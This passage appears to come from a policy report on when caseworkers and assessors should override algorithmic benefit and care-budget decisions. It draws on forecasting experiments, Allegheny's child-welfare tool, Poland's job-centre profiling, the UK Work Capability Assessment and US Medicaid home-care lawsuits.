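Two other recent studies tested generative AI, which produces text in answer to a question, with people who work on public benefits. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles improved their accuracy by an average of 40% in a randomised trial, and helped most with the hardest client scenarios. When staff tried it in their ordinary work for 14 weeks, their use of it tended to decline. In the trial, caseworkers answered multiple-choice questions about programmes such as food assistance, and experts had checked the answers. Whether a family qualifies under published rules has a correct answer, but there is no comparable correct answer for how many hours of support Ruth needs, so her sixteen hours can't be checked in the same way.

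Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, ran a randomised trial with staff who decide benefit claims. They report that the AI may reduce differences between adjudicators. As with assessors' scores, closer agreement would not show that the decisions were right.

### Feedback, reasons, time and order

Assessors can learn when to override only if they find out how their earlier choices turned out. In the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, 818 people made ten forecasts, learned how accurate they had been and then made ten more. After this feedback, a limit of 10 percentiles on adjustments led to better forecasts than no limit. Those who had been able to adjust the model also thought more highly of it.

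Feedback in a disability agency would be slower and, like appeals, would come mostly from people who think they got too little. If an assessor learns mainly about the tool's mistakes and seldom about her own, she may override it too often. The agency could correct this by following up a random sample of her cases, including those where she kept the tool's result.

Having to justify a decision may also help. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues reported an experiment in which students performed a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance were less likely to be misled by it. Vaccaro and colleagues found, however, that explanations from the system made no significant difference on average, and the experiment with Dutch police had the same result.

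Many agencies ask for reasons only when an assessor departs from the algorithm's result. Disagreeing is therefore more work than agreeing, so a busy assessor may accept a result she doubts. An agency that wants assessors to decide carefully whether they agree or disagree could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where the assessor accepts the result.

Time pressure could make that problem worse, though Grimon and Mills did not vary how long their teams had for each family. Their trial suggests that a tool can help busy staff if it saves them a tedious search. Discussions did not become significantly shorter, so the teams may have used the saved effort to think about the case. The benefit might disappear if managers instead gave each team more cases.

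Whether assessors see the algorithm's result before forming their own judgement also matters. In the first forecasting experiment, some participants saw the model's forecast before making their own and could use it as freely as they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by about 8 percentiles on average, compared with about 19 for participants who did not see it. Seeing the forecast first moved people's forecasts closer to it, which helped because the model was usually better, but would do harm when the model was badly wrong.

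An agency that asks assessors what level of support they would have chosen should therefore ask before showing them the algorithm's result. Ruth's assessor might write down sixteen hours if asked first, but settle on twelve if she had already seen the algorithm's ten. Her early answer could still be wrong, and she might then defend it out of pride.

### Testing an override without knowing the right answer

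Most of these experiments depend on a known answer, such as a student's test result or the species of a bird. There is no such answer for support needs, and even an expert panel may be wrong about them.

In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills compared what happened to two groups that differed only by chance, so they did not need to know which children the county should have investigated. An agency could similarly let assessors override the result for one random group of participants but not for another, then count falls, hospital admissions and carers who stop providing help in each group. Other causes of falls, such as loose rugs, should be about equally common in both groups.

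The effect of overrides on outcomes is hard to detect because they change few budgets. Suppose that 10% of participants go into hospital each year for reasons connected with missing care, that assessors override 5% of results, and that each override halves the person's risk. Admissions across the whole group would fall only from 10% to 9.75%. Researchers would need about 220,000 people in each group to detect that difference by the usual statistical standards.

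Researchers could make the trial much smaller by letting every assessor request an override and granting half of the requests at random. Among the people whose assessors request one, admissions would fall from 10% to 5%, so about 430 people in each group would be enough. The planned NDIS rules would have to change first. Some people would also object to refusing care at random when an assessor thinks a participant needs it, although a binding method allows none of these requests. Researchers would also have to ask participants about harms that never lead to a hospital admission, such as the days Ruth spends in bed because nobody comes to help her up.

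## Records of systems in which staff could override

Some welfare and care agencies have let staff override a tool's result for years outside any trial. Researchers can often count how often staff did so, but they seldom know whether the changes helped anyone. The conditions for overriding a tool also vary. A worker may need her supervisor's approval, have a manager who monitors how closely she follows the tool, or have to show that a case meets a legal test.

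### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

When someone phones the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving the worker a score from 1 to 20, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates from public records on everyone involved. One statistical model estimates how likely each child is to enter foster care, and another estimates how likely the child is to be reported again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the family.

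The tool labels a report a "mandatory screen-in" if a child scores 18 or more for risk of foster care placement. A worker can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined 11,802 reports in which workers had a choice. Workers investigated 66% of the reports with this label, so staff overrode about a third of the labels.

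A software fault also made it possible to check whether the county's workers could spot a wrong result. The fault corrupted some of the information in the calculation, often by entering a zero, so workers saw the wrong score for some families. Most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores on the workers' screens with the correct ones.

Workers were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only around 30% of the rest. After investigating, the county opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others. Workers had more trouble with scores that were too high. When the mandatory label appeared by mistake, they still investigated 57% of the time, not far below the 66% for all labelled reports.

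The tool did influence workers. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58% of the reports that a correct calculation would have given the label. Afterwards, they investigated 71%. The share of all reports investigated hardly changed, probably because the county was already investigating as many families as its resources allowed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers caught so many errors because they could still look up the records that the software had misread, and because they had learned to make these decisions before they had a score. Staff who joined later might not do as well.

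Ruth's assessor could catch a wrongly entered rating in much the same way. But Ruth's ratings are correct, and the method does not account for her relapses. The software fault in Allegheny does not show whether workers can recognise a correctly calculated score that fits a family badly.

### Overrides and race

Overrides may reduce errors overall and still treat some groups worse than others. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares the Allegheny workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated as high risk.

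| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The workers' overrides removed most of the racial gap in investigations that the tool would have produced on its own. The comparison slightly overstates their effect, because the simulated rule investigates 58% of all children and the workers investigated fewer than half. In relative terms, Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the tool alone, and were 16% more likely when workers decided. The workers' gap was about the same size before they had the tool, so they seem to have kept their old pattern more than they corrected the tool's.

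Whether a smaller gap is fairer depends on which families needed an investigation. The evidence on accuracy is weak. Stapleton and colleagues originally found that the tool alone would have been correct for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. After the county sent corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. The researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. They also object to the comparison itself because it scores workers on predicting the tool's target outcomes, which workers were not trying to do.

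The Colorado trial in the previous section suggests the opposite about race. Workers who saw the score largely stopped treating low-risk Black children differently from other low-risk children. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-scoring children and rely less on a stereotype. Seeing the score seems to have corrected workers' judgement in Colorado, whereas workers in Allegheny limited the score's effect. An agency would have to check its own records to know which was happening.

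### Poland's one change in a hundred

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and rights, staff interviewed each person at a computer and the software gave every entry a score from 0 to 8. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that 2% of people ended up in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. Critics said that job centres treated people in profile III as not worth the investment.

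A clerk could accept or refuse the computer's profile. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that clerks refused it in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to think about individual decisions and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. The labour ministry had told them that the profile was advice, but also that it wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions, and frequent refusals would have worked against that aim.

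The 1% figure leaves out any discretion counsellors used when recording answers. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 set answers. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that counsellors asked open questions and then chose the set answer themselves. A counsellor who wanted a different profile for someone could have picked a different obstacle, and the statistics would have counted the computer's profile as accepted.

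The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and the set answers from the unemployed person because it worried about cheating. This also made it hard for an honest person to notice if the counsellor had recorded the wrong obstacle. HIIG says the rules made it difficult to change a person's category afterwards. Ruth would be better off in this respect, since she should receive her assessment report before the NDIA sets her budget.

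The system ended after Poland's human rights commissioner challenged it and the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government had not given it a proper basis in statute. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, trace discrepancies between the algorithm and the law to decisions that officials made behind the scenes during its development. Clerks could not have fixed these discrepancies through overrides, because changing one person's profile would have left the same faulty rule in place for the next person.

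### The disputed target for nH Predict

Many older people in the United States get their health insurance through Medicare Advantage, under which private companies provide publicly funded cover. UnitedHealth, the largest of these companies, owns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. The insurer says staff may depart from the estimate, but whether they could do so in practice is disputed.

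InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which said it had internal documents showing that managers had told clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. The company told Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, that the tool is "used as a guide" and does not determine coverage. It says staff apply the government's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

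If the target existed as STAT describes it, workers would have had the formal power to override but a strong reason not to use it, because the target would have left almost no room for judgement. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, one extra day would breach it for any stay shorter than 100 days. If it applied to a worker's average, she could give one patient another day only by sending others home earlier.

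The families of two patients who had died sued in 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to deny care in breach of its insurance agreements and that the tool overrode physicians' decisions, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The company denies this and says the case has no merit. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota calls the case a "putative class action" in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), meaning that no judge has yet approved the families to sue on behalf of everyone affected.

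The parties are still gathering evidence. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge granted all or part of the families' requests for documents in six of seven categories. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, says the ruling suggests insurers may have to disclose how such tools work. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 14 September to name the experts who would support their request to represent a class.

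By August the two sides were arguing about a new defence. The families want to recover part of what members paid for their insurance, and the company wants to argue that courts may not second-guess premiums filed with a regulator. The families say in the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the company should have raised the defence much earlier. No court has yet decided whether the 1% target existed or whether the tool caused anyone to lose care. The documents may eventually show how often staff departed from the estimates and how managers treated those who did.

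### An exception that one in three awards relied on

The UK's Work Capability Assessment determines whether people who claim benefits because of ill health must look for work, and whether they get extra money. People who oppose exceptions often worry that they will grow until they replace the rule, and this assessment is the best test of that worry because the government has counted its exceptions.

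The Department for Work and Pensions' consultation paper *Work Capability Assessment* (2023) explains the rules of the assessment. A health professional compares the claimant with a list of statements, such as being unable to walk more than 50 metres without stopping, and recommends an outcome to an official, who decides. A claimant who scores 15 points on these statements goes into a group that must prepare for work but need not look for it yet. A claimant who meets any one of a stricter set of statements goes into a higher group with no work requirements. In 2023, each claimant in the higher group also received an extra £390.06 a month.

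The official can put a claimant in the higher group even if they meet none of the stricter statements. One ground is that making the claimant work, or prepare for work, would pose "a substantial risk to any person". This exception exists to protect, for example, a man with severe depression who scores few points because he can walk, wash and talk to strangers, but who might try to kill himself if the jobcentre began summoning him to appointments.

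Paul Litchfield's government-commissioned *WCA fifth independent review* found in 2014 that the share of new applicants in the higher group had risen from about 10% to almost 50%. *WCA review author condemns claimants to 5 more years of misery*, published by the claimant advice website Benefits and Work, highlighted his finding that risk of harm had become the most common ground for placing people in the group. Litchfield was particularly concerned about the many people under 25 in the group, most of whom had mental health problems.

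Later figures come from a minister's written answer (UK Parliament, 2026). They cover Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people, but exclude people moving to it from an older sickness benefit.

| Year | Awards on grounds of substantial risk | All awards in the higher group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019/20 | 81,240 | 246,040 | 33% |
| 2020/21 | 52,990 | 186,250 | 28% |
| 2021/22 | 55,780 | 273,180 | 20% |
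| 2022/23 | 48,870 | 327,230 | 15% |
| 2023/24 | 56,130 | 357,190 | 16% |
| 2024/25 | 53,670 | 397,370 | 14% |
| 2025/26 (to November) | 26,280 | 229,020 | 11% |

The worry was partly justified, because the risk rule, which ministers meant for exceptional cases, accounted for a third of awards in 2019/20. But by 2024/25 the number of awards made under that rule had fallen by about a third, while total awards in the higher group had risen by 62%.

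The reason for the fall is not clear from the figures. Officials may have become stricter about what counts as a substantial risk. Claimants may also have begun to qualify under the ordinary statements, in which case the exception was used less but with little effect on who got the money. The figures for the early years are also harder to interpret because, during the pandemic, the department stopped face-to-face assessments and gave priority to people who were likely to get a higher award.

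A benefit cut may have affected how people used the exception. In April 2017 the government stopped paying anything extra to new claimants in the lower group. *Welfare trends report* (2024), from the OBR, the government's independent forecaster, suggests that claimants, assessors and officials may then have become more likely to conclude that placing someone in the lower group would endanger their health. By November 2023, 53% of first decisions put people in the higher group, close to the 56% that had put them in either group just before the cut. The OBR cannot separate this effect from changes in people's health, and the cut cannot explain what Litchfield had found three years earlier. Even so, an official would plausibly look harder for a risk when the alternative was to leave someone with nothing extra.

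#### The attempt to narrow it

Ministers tried to narrow the exception in 2023, when its share of Universal Credit awards had already more than halved. They argued that officials were using it far more often than Parliament had intended and that people in the higher group missed out on help to find work. DWP proposed to abolish it or to exclude people who could manage some minimal preparation for work. The jobcentre would tailor that preparation to the person, and DWP said it did not intend to punish anyone in this position for not taking part.

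In *Reassessing the Work Capability Assessment*, Murphy (2023) agreed that the system could do more to help people into work, but pointed out that the government could have offered that help without cutting anyone's benefit. She concluded that the government also wanted to save money. The charity Money and Mental Health (2023) opposed any change to the exception.

The government chose to keep the exception but narrow it from 2025. Disability Rights UK's *DWP Announces Major WCA Changes for New ESA and UC Claimants* quotes the department's plan to list the circumstances and conditions that would count, including people in crisis and those with active psychotic illness. *Work Capability Assessment Reform* (2024) gives official estimates that this change would leave 163,000 fewer people in the higher group by 2028–29. The department's analysts also expected some claimants to change how they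 approached the assessment to qualify under the remaining statements.

In January 2025 the High Court ruled that the consultation had been unlawful, and the new Labour government dropped the plan that March. The government now intends to abolish the whole assessment and use the one for Personal Independence Payment, a benefit that helps with the extra costs of disability, instead. Big Issue reported a warning that the Personal Independence Payment assessment has no similar exception for people at risk.

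The high figures could also mean that the ordinary statements describe mental illness badly, so officials often need the exception. When Litchfield's review came out, a manager at the charity Disability Rights UK asked, in *Litchfield 5th review published*, why the review had questioned the use of the exception but not the relevance of the ordinary statements or the evidence for them. A flaw in those statements would matter a great deal, since DWP's *Universal Credit Work Capability Assessment statistics, April 2019 to March 2026* record a mental or behavioural disorder in at least 71% of recent decisions, though it may not be the person's main condition. King's College London's *After the WCA* (2024) also concludes that the assessment is fundamentally poor, and finds it no more generous than in 2015 in how many people get extra payments.

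An agency that makes a third of its awards through an exception should look at what the recipients have in common. If most have the same kind of illness, it could write a better rule for that illness and keep the exception for cases nobody foresaw.

### When staff depart from a good score

Overrides can also make results worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) used records from 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone. On average, new staff stayed longer after the firms introduced the test. But managers who more often chose a yellow applicant when a green one was available hired staff who left sooner.

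The study compared managers who faced similar applicants, so a shortage of good candidates does not easily explain the result. The managers had met the applicants and presumably thought they knew something the test did not measure, but on the whole they would have done better to follow the test. However, length of stay is only one measure of a good employee, and the firms did not randomly assign which managers made exceptions.

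De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This helped widen the racial gap in who stayed in jail. They also describe a study from Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to go along with ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

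People may therefore correct errors mainly in one direction. Hotline workers in Allegheny were better at noticing scores that were too low, perhaps because they feared missing a child in danger. Disability assessors under pressure to save money might notice budgets that are too generous and overlook ones that are too low, like Ruth's.

### How to read an override rate

A low override rate could mean that a tool is good, or that staff are too busy or too frightened to change its results. If two agencies each classified 10,000 people and staff overrode 1% of results in both, the identical rates could have different causes.

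| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results from the tool | 150 | 2,000 |
| Wrong results that staff correct | 90 | 90 |
| Correct results that staff change by mistake | 10 | 10 |
| Total overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Errors that remain | 70 | 1,920 |

At both agencies, 90% of the changes staff made are right, so both look excellent if only the overrides are checked. They differ in the 9,900 results that staff left alone, of which 60 are wrong at agency A and 1,910 at agency B. A panel could tell the agencies apart by reassessing a random sample of just 200 of these results from each, without seeing the tool's result. It would expect to find about one error at agency A and 39 at agency B.

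Agency B would need to know why its staff let so many errors through. It could have assessors record the level they would choose before they see the tool's result, which would also guard against automation bias. If they disagree with the tool in 15% of cases but override only 1%, something is deterring them from overriding. If they disagree in only 1% of cases, they are not noticing the errors, and a simpler override form would make little difference. Staff who fear their supervisors may not record an honest opinion, so the agency would have to keep these answers from managers.

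Other records could help to identify anything that deters staff from overriding the tool. An agency could compare override rates under different supervisors, and see whether an assessor's rate changes when she moves to another team with similar clients. It could count the override requests that supervisors refuse as well as those they approve, and look for any target for agreement with the tool. The software could also log each time an assessor sees a result, goes back to change an answer and runs the tool again. If this happens often, the official override rate is too low, because staff are changing answers to get the results they want instead of overriding.

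High override rates need the same careful interpretation. Allegheny staff overrode a third of the mandatory labels, but the calls contained information that the tool did not use, so many of those overrides may have been what the county wanted. The same rate would be much more worrying for a tool meant to use all the relevant information.

An agency could also recreate Allegheny's accident without putting anyone at risk, by mixing fictional cases with wrong results into assessors' training or routine quality checks and counting how many of the errors they catch. Some results should be too high and others too low, in case staff notice only one kind. The cases would have to look ordinary, because assessors who recognised a test would check it more carefully than they check real people's results.

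## United States court cases on algorithmic cuts to home care

American lawsuits have revealed more about how care budgets work than most agencies' own checks, because a judge can order a state to hand over its data and make its officials testify. Idaho's department, for example, admitted that it had never checked how many people its formula left with too little money.

The cases below concern Medicaid, the health programme that the federal government and the states jointly fund for Americans on low incomes. States can use it to pay for help at home and in the community for people who would qualify for care in an institution.

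### Arkansas replaces its nurses' judgement

For about 17 years, state nurses in Arkansas assessed people who needed help at home and used their professional judgement to set each person's weekly hours of care. From January 2016, software used the answers to a 286-question assessment to place each person in one of 23 groups. The state assigned each group a number of weekly hours, from 6 to 81. As the Arkansas Supreme Court explained in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), nurses could not move a person to another group to account for that person's particular needs.

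Seven people sued in January 2017 and gave these accounts of their hours:

| Plaintiff | Main conditions | Hours before | Hours after | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledgerwood | Cerebral palsy | 56 | 32 | 43% |
| Jones | Cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis | 40 | 19 | 53% |
| Sanders | Heart, lung and kidney disease | 48 | 21 | 56% |
| Strope | Paralysis from a broken neck | 56 | About 32 | 43% |
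| Winston | Severe spinal conditions | 44 | 22 | 50% |
| Wolf | Quadriplegia | 56 | 37 | 34% |
| Yarra | Amputated leg, nerve damage | 42 | 33 | 21% |

Louella Jones's testimony is stronger evidence that the new figure was wrong than the cut itself, because the nurses may have been too generous. She told the court that she could not afford extra care and had no family or friends nearby. After the cut she had to stay in soiled clothes, which irritated her skin, and she went without food because she could not prepare meals.

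The lawsuit also uncovered mistakes in the software. The Markup (2020) reports that the company implementing the tool had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced care hours for hundreds of people. Two of the seven plaintiffs had cerebral palsy, though the outlet does not report whether the mistake affected them. As in Poland, overrides would have helped only one person at a time, and a nurse who noticed a low result would probably have assumed it was an unusual case.

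In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs, because they faced serious harm and would probably win on the question of public notice. Arkansas law requires an agency to give public notice before it adopts a rule. The notice of the change did not mention the new method, and the department told people in the programme by letter that they would "continue to receive the same services" under a new name. The court did not consider whether the state could stop nurses from changing the result.

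On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule. The department then brought the same method back through an emergency rule. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018), Griffen ordered the state to stop again a week after his first order. He also held the department in contempt of court.

The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in April 2019. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the court reasoned that the department had used the state's emergency procedure correctly and so had not disobeyed the order. The chief justice dissented and accused the department of getting around the order by "running to the legislature", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. By then a permanent rule had been in force since 1 October 2018, and the court dismissed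 the state's other appeal because nothing remained to decide (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019, opinion of 11 April).

The plaintiffs had therefore won time and a public process, but no right to a nurse's judgement. Arkansas later moved to another tool, and more people sued. In *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie* (2022; opinion available from Justia), three people who had each received 30 to 33 hours of care a week said that the new tool had cut hours for two of them and ended the third's care. They also complained that the notices did not explain why. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit let their claims proceed without deciding whether the claims were true.

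Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who designs such systems, doubts that the public needs to understand the formula. In the University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, he calls the demand for this "really strange". He sympathises with those who lost hours, and he advises states to let people keep their old hours or to adjust them gradually. Either measure would have spared Jones a sudden cut, but people new to the programme would still have received whatever hours the faulty software calculated.

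### Idaho's formula and its missing data

In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities sued after the state cut their budgets in July 2011. Assessors working for a contractor interviewed each person, usually along with a guardian or relative, filled in a form of about six pages and entered the answers into a computer. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, shows how the software calculated one woman's budget. It started with a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further additions and subtractions to reach the final amount.

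The woman's plan of services had to fit within that budget. If she appealed, a hearing officer could send the plan back to the department but could not change the budget or approve a service the department had refused. Ruth will be in much the same position at the Australian tribunal.

The state had based the formula on 3,512 participants' records from 2009 and 2010. It discarded about 1,300 of them as plainly wrong. Many of the rest had incomplete payment totals, identity numbers that matched nobody, or unbelievable figures, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. The region around Caldwell had too few records for its size, so the formula may have fitted people there less well.

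The department argued that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound result. Sample size was only part of the problem, because people whose records have missing information may differ from everyone else. Chief Judge B. Lynn Winmill also thought that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found.

One official estimated that up to 10% of participants got an inadequate budget, and another estimated about 15%. In a programme of around 3,600 people, that would be up to 360 people by the first estimate and about 540 by the second. The department replied that the average participant spent less than their budget allowed. The judge was not persuaded, because hundreds of people could still have too little even if most had enough.

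Idaho once let staff reconsider the formula's result, and they increased 62% of the budgets. The state then abolished this step. In the "informal review" that remained, one of two managers could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. A separate "exception review" excluded about a third of participants because they did not qualify for certain intensive services.

#### What the judge required

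The US Constitution forbids a state from taking away benefits to which a person is entitled without "due process", meaning a fair procedure. To decide what is fair, judges weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards against the cost to the government. On 28 March 2016, Judge Winmill held that Idaho's budget tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily.

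He also found several faults in the way people could challenge a budget. The department had no written definition of "health and safety", and a manager testified that she relied on her own judgement. The department did not explain its refusals. Participants could look at parts of the booklet that assessors used for scoring, but they could not copy it or use it at a hearing, because the publisher wanted to protect its copyright. A few points in the scores could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Assessors copied these scores by hand from many pages onto worksheets, and a participant who suspected a mistake in them had no way to prove it.

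Many participants could not manage an appeal alone. Almost 39% had no legal guardian, and hearings usually lasted two to four hours and took many more hours to prepare for. When a lawyer asked how the department made sure that someone without family, a guardian or a willing volunteer could appeal, the manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

Winmill ordered the state to file four plans within 90 days: to give participants access to the booklet, to find each of them a suitable helper, to define "health and safety", and to improve the tool and test it regularly. He did not order the state to bring back the reconsideration step, give hearing officers power over the budget or let assessors override the formula.

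In June 2016, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) also gave participants the right to inspect and copy the budget methods and the data behind them. Ritchie Eppink, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told the US Senate in *AI in Government* (2023) that they had been able to see the formulas only because they sued.

#### A settlement that ran out of tools

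Idaho agreed to build a new budget tool, and Winmill approved the settlement in January 2017. Until the tool is ready, participants keep the highest budget they have had since 1 July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. This restored the money to people whose budgets the old formula had cut, without anyone having to decide what each person needed. It helps less for people who joined later and have only had budgets from the disputed formula. The state also pays trained helpers to assist with appeals.

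The new tool was to be based on the Supports Intensity Scale. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had reviewed the scale alongside two alternatives, but apparently nobody asked whether its user's manual could be made public. When the lawyers later requested the manual for participants, the publisher, AAIDD, refused. The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) quotes the court's August 2023 ruling that setting budgets with the scale while withholding its manual "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process". AAIDD stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to look for another tool. The NDIA, which is also using a licensed tool, could avoid this problem by settling what participants may see before it sets any budgets.

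Idaho missed a court deadline of June 2022. On 31 March 2025, in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the department in contempt, though Judge Winmill accepted that it had made serious efforts. The plaintiffs wanted him to stop the department from using the old formula unless a participant chose it. Each person's budget would instead have been the cost of the services the department approved for them, which would have given its staff's judgement far more weight.

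Winmill refused. The change would have needed approval from federal officials and state legislators, and the department warned that it could raise costs and lead to waiting lists. He also thought it would delay the new tool. After more than 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise the reform of whole state departments.

By January 2026 Idaho was "back to square one" with its budget model, according to a department document, *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (Idaho Legislature, 2026). The document proposed removing funding that legislators had approved in 2022 for services linked to the settlement. The legislature then cut disability providers' pay rates by $21.8 million for the year from July 2026, News From The States reported, and one provider warned that some could close. Participants who won access to a formula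 may therefore still have trouble finding someone to provide the care. Legislators chose to make the cut, so it would be unfair to blame the lawsuit alone.

### West Virginia closes a routine exception

West Virginia once had something close to an override. A private contractor, APS Healthcare, assessed people with intellectual and developmental disabilities and used an algorithm to calculate their budgets. According to The Dominion Post, from 2011 the algorithm set some budgets too high and regularly set others too low, but people who asked for more usually got it. The West Virginia Press Association reports that the contractor made these decisions independently.

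In September 2014 the state discovered how often this was happening and told the contractor to stop. The calculation stayed the same, but low results became much harder to change because requests now had to go through an appeal, and officials routinely denied them.

The routine extra payments may have been correcting a bad formula, or the contractor may have been too easily persuaded. The news reports include no independent assessment of need, so they can't settle which. They do show that a tool can seem acceptable for years because staff are quietly correcting its results. Before ending such a practice, an agency should find out why staff were doing it.

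On 13 September 2016 Judge Thomas E. Johnston ordered the state to restore the plaintiffs' 2014 budgets. The West Virginia Record's *Federal judge grants preliminary injunction in Medicaid lawsuit* reports that the order covered five people, who had shown that they would probably win their claim about fair procedure. The algorithm was "secret and proprietary", so outsiders could not tell which facts it used or how much weight it gave them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Michael T. v. Bowling* records that later that month Johnston allowed the case to proceed on behalf of everyone in the programme subject to the algorithm. A year later he declined to extend the restored budgets to all of them.

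The state then designed a new method, which it told The Dominion Post was transparent and based on where a person lives and how well they function. The result was no longer a limit, because a member could exceed it through an exceptions process run by the state. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the changes also included a clearer budget letter, and people could receive services above the budget if they would otherwise have to enter an institution.

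Johnston lifted his order in March 2018 so that the new system could begin, according to *Michael T. v. Crouch*, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia. That September, he dismissed the case as moot because the change had ended the dispute. In his dismissal order, *T. et al v. Bowling et al* (2018), he also denied both sides' requests for judgment on the merits. The case therefore supports publishing the method and allowing exceptions to its result, but the court made no final ruling on whether the exceptions process worked well enough. Data on how often the state grants exceptions would be better evidence of that.

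The state had reason to watch its spending. By 2018, the programme served 4,684 people and had more than 1,300 on its waiting list, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia.

### Which rulings concern human judgement

Advocates sometimes cite these cases as authority for keeping a human in charge of the decision. Most of the rulings concern something else.

| Ruling | What the court decided | Effect on human judgement |
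|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, 2017 and 2018 | The state had not given proper notice of its new rule | None, since the state could adopt the same method properly |
| Arkansas, 2019 | The state had made its emergency rule correctly | None, and the rule kept the same method |
| Idaho, 2016 | The tool was arbitrary and the review process unfair | Reviewers must follow written standards and explain refusals |
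| Idaho, 2025 | The state was in contempt for its delay | The judge refused to let approved plans set the budget |
| West Virginia, 2016 | The secret algorithm was probably unfair | No general power to override, but five people got their old budgets back |
| West Virginia, 2018 | The new method left no live dispute | No final ruling on the exceptions process |

Idaho's 2016 ruling comes closest to requiring human judgement, because Winmill treated a working review as essential where a tool was bound to make mistakes. But he also objected to how the reviewers used their judgement. An American judge might find it as unfair as a secret formula if Ruth's delegate could override her budget whenever he thought it right, and refuse Colin without giving a reason.

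This objection predates the algorithms. In 2004 people in another West Virginia care programme won back benefits the state had ended, after complaining of poor notices and a lack of clear standards, according to the National Health Law Program's *Cyrus ex rel. McSweeney v. Nusbaum*. The principle applies to a person who decides without clear standards as much as to software.

Disability discrimination law may provide a stronger basis for exceptions. The Supreme Court held in *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999) that states may not needlessly segregate disabled people in institutions, so a person can challenge a cut that creates a serious risk of having to move into one. Whether a cut creates that risk depends on the person's health, family and alternatives, so a judge has to look beyond the formula. Winmill would not assume that every budget cut did so, and left the question to be decided person by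 person. This kind of claim would not help someone like Ruth if ten hours a week left her in bed during relapses but still able to live at home.

Ruth could not bring these constitutional claims in Australia. Her lawyers would have to rely on the NDIS Act, its rules and the grounds of judicial review described earlier.

### Why the cases give no error rate

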